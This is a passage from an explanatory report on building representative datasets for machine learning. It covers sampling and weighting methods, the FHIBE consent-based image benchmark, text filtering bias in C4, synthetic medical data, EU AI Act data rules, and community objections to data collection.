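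The same study shows why a smaller gap is not always an improvement. When training included both sexes, the model found 76.0% of women's faces and 73.0% of men's. When training excluded women, it found 74.5% and 73.1%. The gap halved because the model became worse at finding women.

A dataset can also match its population and still produce models that work badly for a small group. Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, trained five models on HAM10000, a widely used collection of skin images from Australia and Austria. About 5% of the images are thought to show darker skin, which may roughly match the population they came from. The researchers tested the models on 167 images from Bogotá. All five found a smaller share of the cancers in people with darker skin, and their cancer warnings for these patients were also correct less often.

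All the test images came from Bogotá, so the change of country alone cannot explain a gap between patients there, though it might have affected the two groups differently. The test was small, and the five results are not independent because the models shared training and test images. The study also doesn't show how many more images of darker skin would have closed the gap. Morales-Forero and colleagues propose judging whether data are representative by how well the resulting model predicts for each group. This is a sensible test of a finished model, but developers can't use it to decide in advance what to collect.

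### Ways to choose or correct a sample

In stratified sampling, the developer divides the population into groups, or strata, and samples at random within each. A simple random sample of 10,000 would usually contain between 80 and 120 people from a group that is 1% of the population, while a stratified sample can contain exactly 100. The statistician Jerzy Neyman helped establish the method in 1934. As Chasalow and Levy explain, Neyman used "representative" to describe the sampling method instead of the sample. On this view, a group's share of the sample can differ from its share of the population, as long as the statistician knows each person's chance of selection and adjusts for it.

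Stratifying works only for characteristics the developer knows before sampling, and the strata soon become too small as more characteristics are added. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used three age ranges, two sexes and nine racial categories, which made 54 strata. The roughly 280 Native Americans in their data were spread over six of these, an average of 47 in each. Adding education and occupation would have left some strata empty.

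Oversampling means including more people from a small group than its share of the population would give. This supplies new information about the group, but it distorts overall averages unless the developer corrects for it, as the lender's approval rate of 42.5% showed. Developers also use "oversampling" to mean copying existing records, which is much less useful. Copying 100 people's records 50 times produces 5,000 rows but still describes only 100 people, and a flexible model may memorise their records.

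Weighting corrects the proportions after collection by making some records count more than others. Suppose a sample of 1,000 includes 100 people from group B, but the group makes up half of the people the model will score. Each record from group B then gets a weight of 5, and each from group A a weight of 0.56. A standard formula estimates how many equally weighted records these are worth:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

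The answer is about 360, so weighting has corrected the average but greatly increased random variation. Weighting also can't make up for people missing from the data. If the 100 people from group B include no seasonal workers, weighting can't show how seasonal workers repay.

Rolf and colleagues proved that if the weights are not the most efficient ones, a different mix of records with different weights can estimate the same average loss with less random variation. In their experiments, weighting helped most when one group was very scarce, but it helped less than starting with a suitable mix of data. It had little effect on two tasks and made predictions of book ratings worse. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting can disappear during training in large networks.

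Adaptive collection starts with a small pilot and uses the results to decide what to collect next. Rolf and colleagues tried this on book reviews, starting with 2,500 from each of two genres. They fitted their formula to the pilot data and chose the mix that should minimise error in the worse genre. On average, this mix did better on that measure than equal numbers or population proportions, without increasing overall error. But the recommendations varied widely between pilots. For a new dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82% across ten pilots.

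A simpler version always collects more data from the group with the highest error. If more data cannot reduce that group's error, perhaps because the available features carry little information about the group, its error will stay the highest and the developer will waste the whole budget on it. Better features would probably help more.

### Does representative data make a model fair?

People who call for representative data often assume that it would be enough to make a model fair. Spelled out, the argument is:

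1. The training data represent the people the model will score.
2. A model trained on such data predicts equally well for every group.
3. A model that predicts equally well for every group treats the groups fairly.

The first premise is partly a forecast, because the model will score people in the future and all its data come from the past. Chasalow and Levy describe a dispute over such a forecast in the 1880s. US life insurers charged African Americans the same premiums as white customers but paid only two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing the 1870 census and other evidence of higher mortality. Campaigners questioned whether these data represented the future, since death rates from the era of slavery need not continue. They also argued that equal treatment was a right whatever the death rates were. Several northern states passed laws against the practice.

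The second premise is false if "representative" means that the data mirror the population. In the lender's example, a dataset that mirrored the population gave an error of 20% in group B and 11% in group A. Coverage reduces this problem, but it cannot fix a label that is less accurate for one group than for another, or a shared weight that suits neither group, such as the one for time spent in a job.

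The third premise depends on how fairness is defined. When base rates differ between two groups, even a perfect model selects the groups at different rates, so it fails demographic parity. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) offers a way to measure such a gap in the data before anyone chooses a model. One of its measures takes the true probability of the outcome given a person's features and compares its average in the two groups.

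Suppose that in both groups, 80% of people with a steady income repay their loans, as do 20% of people without a steady income. If 50% of group A and 38% of group B have a steady income, the average probability of repayment is 50% in group A and about 43% in group B. A model trained on unlimited, perfectly sampled data would still have this 7-point difference and would learn it more precisely. Rudoler and colleagues estimate such gaps with a confidence interval, which helps a lender that retrains often to tell a lasting difference from one that arose by chance in a single model.

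A violation in the data passes to a decision rule that simply follows accurate predictions. Their claim that it passes to any rule learned from the data is too strong, because the lender could use different features or, where the law allows, set different thresholds. Whether the resulting gap is unfair depends on why fewer people in group B have a steady income and what the lender owes them.

Representative data is therefore not sufficient for fairness. It isn't always necessary for training either, since some models did equally well on groups missing from their further training. But nobody could have known this without testing the models on those groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true positive rate of 80% in group A but 70% in group B, the lender needs a test set with about 165 people from group B who would repay. If group B is 1% of applicants and half of that group would repay,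 a test set that mirrored the population would need about 33,000 people to include that many.

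## How representative datasets are built

A lender may know that it needs about 165 creditworthy applicants from group B to test its model, but it still has to find them, get their agreement and record their details accurately. People can drop out of the data at each of these steps.

Two papers draw on the experience of people who build representative datasets and show where problems arise. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sony's AI division built FHIBE, a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas, to test computer vision models, which analyse pictures. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 30 people in universities and companies who had each built at least one dataset meant to be fair, mostly of images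 or text. Most of the interviewees came from North America and Europe. Sony funded both projects and several researchers worked on both, so the papers are not fully independent.

### Defining the population

The first step is to write down who the model will score, where and under what conditions. The lender should describe the people likely to apply in its new region, including seasonal workers and recent immigrants, instead of starting from its existing customers. It can then set a target for each group.

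Curators told Zhao and colleagues that they could not make a dataset diverse in every way at once. One, who wanted variety in race, place and time of day, said, "Once you clamp on one, the other one goes away." Categories also have to suit the place. Another curator pointed out that race works differently in South Asia than in America, so a dataset balanced by American racial categories could miss the divisions that matter in South Asia.

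Sony's team aimed for roughly equal numbers of people in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, a sensible target for a test set, but missed it. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that younger people and those of African or Asian ancestry are over-represented, while older people and those with lighter skin are under-represented.

### Reaching people

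Few developers have a list of the population that they could sample at random, so most collect data through whatever channel they can afford. One curator who collected pictures from the web found plenty from India, Japan and the United States but struggled to find any from the Middle East and Africa. Another wanted new photographs from remote regions, which would have required supplying smartphones and hiring local staff.

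Sony's team used data vendors, companies that pay large pools of online workers for small tasks. It considered ten vendors, tested six and selected four, three of which supplied the images. The table compares the resulting dataset with FACET and COCO, two datasets of existing photographs that researchers have used for fairness tests.

| Share of images from | FHIBE | FACET | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
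| Africa | 44.7% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Asia and Oceania | 40.6% | 36.2% | 11.4% |
| Europe | 4.4% | 49.8% | 34.2% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4.2% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| North America | 6.0% | 7.7% | 48.3% |

FHIBE fills the largest gap in the other two datasets, but it doesn't mirror the world's population either. Only about 450 of its images come from Europe, and low-income countries supplied 0.3% of the total.

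In health research, the best-known attempt to reach neglected groups is All of Us, a US National Institutes of Health programme that aims to enrol at least a million people. It recruits partly through local health centres and community organisations, and asks participants to share health records, survey answers and biological samples. The programme reported in *Nature* in 2024 that 77% of the 245,388 people whose genomes it had sequenced came from communities that medical research had historically under-represented. A developer could use such data to check a diagnostic model on groups that most hospitals' records barely cover. But the participants are volunteers, so diabetes, for example, may be more or less common among them than in the US population.

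### Recruitment and consent

FHIBE's participants had to be adults. Before they began, the vendors told them the pay range and the risks, including that strangers might use their pictures for deepfakes. Everyone in a photograph had to sign a consent form that covered the publication of their face, body and personal details. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders who had not agreed, then checked each picture by hand.

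Some of these safeguards narrowed the range of people who could take part. All the materials were in English, and participants had to answer two of three language questions correctly to show that they could understand what they were signing. To avoid pressure, the team told vendors not to pay for referrals or help people sign up. Both rules protect consent, but they favour people who read English and are used to online forms. The project also excluded residents of mainland China and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, four states that are home to about a quarter of Americans. Several of these states have strict biometric data laws, which probably explains at least part of the exclusion.

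IBM had taken a very different approach with Diversity in Faces, which it released to researchers in January 2019 to help developers make face recognition less biased. The company selected about a million faces from a public archive of Creative Commons-licensed Flickr photographs and added facial measurements and estimates of age and gender. Two months later, NBC News reported that IBM had not asked the people in the pictures, and that getting a photograph removed was very difficult in practice. Illinois residents then sued under a state law that requires consent before a company collects biometric data.

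Xiang and colleagues say that many developers wrongly believe a Creative Commons licence settles such privacy questions. The copyright owner, usually the photographer, grants the licence, which lets others copy the picture, but the person in it may never have agreed to anything. Only four of the 27 earlier datasets that Xiang and colleagues compared with FHIBE mentioned consent, and creators had withdrawn seven of the 27.

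### Pay, cost and fraud

Vendors had to pay FHIBE's participants at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time each task took, and the median payment to people in the photographs was 12 times that. The images cost about $308,500, and checking, legal work and software cost about $450,000 more. These figures leave out the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

The team collected 28,703 images but kept 10,318. It rejected 6,868 for poor quality or for breaking the project's rules, and 5,855, a fifth of the total, for problems with consent or copyright forms. Collection therefore cost about $11 per image received, or $30 per image kept. At that price, collecting a million photographs, the size of IBM's dataset, would cost $30 million before any checking.

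Another 3,848 images, from 1,718 people, looked suspicious. Some were already on the internet, and others did not match the details submitted with them. The team then searched by hand for pictures of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found 14 of them online. At the same rate, pictures of nearly 60 of the other 1,617 would also have been online. That does not prove fraud, because people may submit pictures they have also posted elsewhere.

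Vendors paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people. Xiang and colleagues suspect that this well-intentioned practice encouraged others to cheat by sending in pictures of people from those groups. The suspicious images did show older and lighter-skinned people more often than the other images, so removing the suspicious ones made the dataset less balanced.

Many of the curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed also complained about money. One had trouble finding medical experts to label X-rays and other scans, even at $75 to $100 an hour. Several said that the field gives little credit for their work, and one called data "a second-class citizen in ML research". A curator who worked with commercial clients said that some saw no reason to care about the last 1% of customers. An organisation that thinks this way will not pay for extra records from group B, even if a few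 hundred would greatly improve its test.

### Recording group membership

Asking people is usually the most reliable way to find out which group they belong to. FHIBE's participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. According to the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), they had to name at least one region of ancestry, such as Africa, but could choose several and could leave out the sub-region. The team asked for pronouns because people generally share them more openly than their sex or gender identity, and for ancestry because racial categories differ between countries. Questions about disability and pregnancy were optional, and the team published only the totals for those answers.

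These choices limit what a tester can measure. Someone could use FHIBE to check a model's results by pronoun but not by disability. Detailed categories also divide the data into small groups. Age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together give 1,234 combinations, with a median of nine images each.

Developers who reuse existing records have even less choice. Two curators objected to medical data that recorded gender only as male or female, but they had no other data to work with.

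### Annotation

Annotators add labels that participants cannot easily supply. For FHIBE, they outlined faces and bodies and marked points such as elbows. When the team had the same 70 images annotated several times, agreement on these outlines and points was above 90%. For attributes such as hairstyle, agreement was above 80% between annotators at the same vendor but only 70% between vendors. A gap in a model's results between two hairstyles could therefore partly reflect which vendor labelled the images.

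Some labels depend on who assigns them. One curator found that local experts labelled a region's buildings much better than outsiders did. But vendors often keep annotators' backgrounds secret, and in some countries it may be illegal to ask about them.

Dataset builders usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which can erase a minority's view. Suppose a fifth of annotators belong to a group that recognises a certain comment as an insult, and nobody else does. If five annotators chosen at random vote on it, the chance that at least three will call it an insult is only about 6%. Later users can see the disagreement if the dataset keeps every annotator's answer, as FHIBE does where several people labelled the same item.

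### What FHIBE revealed about existing models

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test models for eight tasks, such as finding faces and checking whether two pictures show the same person. The largest gaps were between groups defined by several characteristics at once. Models more often did best on people who were aged 18 to 29, had lighter skin or were of Asian ancestry, and worst on those who were 50 or over, had darker skin or were of African ancestry. But the pattern varied. One face detector did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, and another on a group of men of European ancestry. (The dataset records pronouns, so "men" here means people who use "he".)

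The detailed labels also suggested causes. Face detectors did worse on men, and baldness was a significant factor for one detector. Models that compare faces were less accurate for women, whose hairstyles varied more between pictures. A developer could make the model less sensitive to hair, which might help more than adding pictures of women. These explanations come from statistical associations, so a developer would still need to check that the change worked.

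Models that locate people in pictures were more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE, but for people with lighter skin on FACET. When the researchers looked at one model's results on only the FHIBE images that showed most of the body, they found no significant difference by skin tone. They concluded that hidden body parts probably caused most of the gap, although having fewer images would also make a real difference harder to detect.

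The researchers also tested two general-purpose models, CLIP and BLIP-2, which were already several years old. CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of men but 38% of women, as if a person were male by default. When asked what crime someone in a picture had committed, BLIP-2 gave offensive answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

A model that does well on FHIBE may do worse on other images. FHIBE's subjects tend to be centred and close to the camera, and in many tasks models performed better on it than on web photographs. On a measure of visual variety, FHIBE scored 70, compared with 86 to 151 for three web datasets and 29 to 42 for two earlier datasets made with consent.

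FHIBE is also only for testing. Its terms forbid using it to train models, except for tools that detect or reduce bias. According to Hutiri and Hoag, the terms also forbid using it to evaluate systems for law enforcement and some high-risk systems in work, education and immigration. These limits respect what participants agreed to, but they mean FHIBE cannot be used to test some of the systems in which a biased result would do the most harm.

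### Filtering text

Developers of language models collect far more text from the web than they want, then use automatic filters to remove what looks like spam, abuse or poor writing. One curator told Zhao and colleagues that such "quality" filters had removed African American and Hispanic American vernacular because it was not "perfect English".

Jesse Dodge and colleagues measured this effect in 2021 in C4, a widely used collection of English web pages. Its creators had deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. This filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. If African American English had made up 10% of the pages before filtering and the rest had been White-aligned, its share would have fallen to about 6.4%. The filter would have unintentionally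 left a language model with less of the dialect to learn from.

More recent projects adapt the filter to the language. FineWeb2, which the AI company Hugging Face first released in December 2024 and described in a paper in 2025, covers more than 1,000 languages and sets filtering thresholds for each using statistics from that language. This prevents a rule based on typical English word lengths from deleting good text in Finnish, for example. But it does not solve the problem in C4, because software that sorts text by language will usually group African American English with other English. A developer can check for this problem by running the filter on samples of each dialect and comparing how much text it keeps.

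Filtering can't help when a language has little text online. African Next Voices, a project that began releasing data in 2025, instead recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages.

### Documentation

Anyone who reuses a dataset needs to know whom it leaves out. FHIBE's datasheet answers a standard list of questions about who took part, how the team found them, what they agreed to and which uses are forbidden. It shows, for example, that Illinois residents were not eligible.

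In health care, the international group STANDING Together published 29 recommendations in 2024 after consulting more than 350 people in 58 countries. Under these recommendations, dataset creators should describe which groups are missing and why, how they recorded characteristics such as ethnicity, and any known biases. Those who use the data should check how well a model works for the groups at risk and report what they find. If someone had already noticed that medical costs understated Black patients' needs in the hospital data described earlier, such documentation could have warned developers, but it would not have corrected the label.

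Documentation also does not control what people do with a dataset. Curators told Zhao and colleagues that they usually could not tell who was using their data, because someone might cite the paper only for its ideas. Sony requires users to open an account and state their purpose, which at least gives it a list of people to contact.

### Updating and deleting

FHIBE's participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. When someone withdraws, Sony removes their pictures, publishes a new version of the dataset and tells every user to delete the old one. It has promised to replace withdrawn images where it can, so the dataset keeps its size and variety. But withdrawal does not affect software or publications that others have already produced from the data, as participants were told when they signed up.

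Datasets can also shrink unintentionally. Some curators publish links to pictures instead of the pictures themselves to avoid breaking copyright law, and the links gradually stop working. Suppose a dataset starts with 1,000 links for each of two groups, and 5% of group A's and 20% of group B's fail each year. After three years, 857 remain for group A and 512 for group B. The dataset would no longer have the balance its creators documented, and developers who downloaded it in different years would be testing on different sets of pictures.

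### Synthetic data

If real records from a small group are scarce, a developer can use a generative model to produce artificial ones. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tried this in three medical fields in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. They trained an image generator on real images, then used it to make new ones with a chosen diagnosis and, in some versions, a chosen characteristic such as sex. They produced equal numbers for each sex or hospital but kept each disease as common as before. They then trained a diagnostic model on the real and artificial images together. The table compares its results with those of a model trained without artificial images.

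| Task | Performance in a new setting | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cancer in tissue samples | Accuracy 48.5% higher | 20 points smaller between the original hospitals |
| Finding five conditions in chest X-rays | Average score 5.2% higher | 44.6% smaller between the sexes in the new setting |
| Recognising high-risk skin conditions | Share detected 63.5% higher | 7.5 times smaller between the sexes in the new setting |

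The improvements are relative, and some have simpler explanations. For the tissue samples, artificial images were only 3.2% better than the old technique of randomly altering the colours of real ones. For the skin conditions, the researchers had deliberately cut one sex to at most 100 training images. They had also trained the generator on real, unlabelled images from the new setting, which may have contributed to the gain. The chest X-ray result is stronger evidence, because they trained the generator without any data from the second dataset.

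Artificial records can also be wrong. *Explanatory Debiasing* (Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a generated patient recorded as obese but with a body mass index below 18, which is underweight. The paper presents a tool that lets medical staff limit what the generator produces and remove implausible records. In a study with 35 healthcare experts, this reduced under-representation without making the model less accurate. But the usual measures of representation count records, so adding artificial ones improves these measures almost automatically, whether or not the model makes better decisions about the under-represented group.

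A generator can reproduce and recombine patterns from its training data, but it cannot add information about people missing from those data. If the lender's records include no seasonal workers from group B, a generator trained on them cannot show how those workers repay. If staff recorded group B's late payments more strictly, the artificial records will tend to show the same bias.

Artificial records are even less suitable for testing. With 100 real applicants from group B, the margin of error for the group's true positive rate was about 14 points. If the lender generated 5,000 more from those 100, the standard formula would give a margin of about 2 points, but the lender would have learned nothing new about group B. Ktena and colleagues say that artificial images should only supplement real ones, and that developers should test the resulting models on real data.

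### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets a legal standard for datasets in "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the current text, requires data for training, validation and testing to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and circumstances of use. Developers must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's output affects its later input, as in the policing example. The Commission's summary on the same page is stricter than the law, because it says that datasets must be "representative, and free of errors".

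Article 10 sets no minimum number of records. If 100 of the 10,000 people in a lender's test data were from group B, the lender could argue that this share matched its applicants. A regulator could reply that the article also requires the lender to examine the model for bias, and that 100 people are too few to do so. The regulator's argument seems stronger, but no court has settled the question because the rule does not apply yet.

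The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it, citing delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. These are the dates now:

| High-risk system | When Article 10 applies |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as hiring or credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
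| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older system | Only after a significant change in its design |

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the first two. An "older" system is one that was on the market or in use before the relevant date. A lender that introduced a credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without meeting Article 10, unless the lender significantly changed the model's design. This is a serious gap, because a change in applicants can make a model biased even when its design stays the same.

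Another amendment makes such bias easier to detect. Developers of high-risk systems were already allowed to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a, in force since July 2026, extends that permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. The lender could now record applicants' ethnicity to check a model it had bought for bias, though this part of the article does not require it to.

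An organisation that uses sensitive data to correct bias must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In January 2026, data protection authorities asked for such processing to remain "strictly necessary", the National Law Review reports, and the final text uses those words. The rules suit a single check better than years of monitoring, because the lender would need to know the group membership of each new set of applicants. Since the data cannot be shared, outside auditors might also have to rely on totals calculated by the organisation they are auditing, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.

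### Objections from the people asked to contribute

Some people do not want to be in these datasets, even if their absence makes a model less accurate for them. One reason is exploitation. In 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that a contractor working for Google had offered $5 gift cards for face scans and had sought out homeless Black people in Atlanta. Workers said managers had encouraged them to hide what the scans were for. Google wanted its phones to recognise darker-skinned faces better, and suspended the project after the report. A curator whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed saw "a particular kind of colonial impulse" in collecting data as cheaply as possible to the detriment of the people it describes. Paying people fairly and telling them honestly what their data is for addresses much of this objection, as FHIBE shows, but makes the data expensive.

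Representative datasets do not resolve the objection that the system itself is harmful. Nabil Hassein, a Black software developer, argued in 2017 against making face recognition work better on Black people, because police would use it against them. On this view, a dataset that closes the accuracy gap makes surveillance more effective. Better accuracy could also prevent some wrongful arrests, so people in the same group may reasonably disagree. A fairness test cannot settle that disagreement, because it measures how well a system works for each group, not whether anyone should use it.

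Consent from individuals may not be enough. Tribal leaders objected when the All of Us programme began enrolling Native Americans before it had finished consulting tribal governments, because one person's genome also contains information about relatives and the wider community. The programme held back Native participants' data while it consulted the tribes.

Some communities prefer to collect the data themselves. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading Māori sentences and gathered more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own Māori speech recognition system and kept control over who else could use them, refusing to hand them to outside companies.
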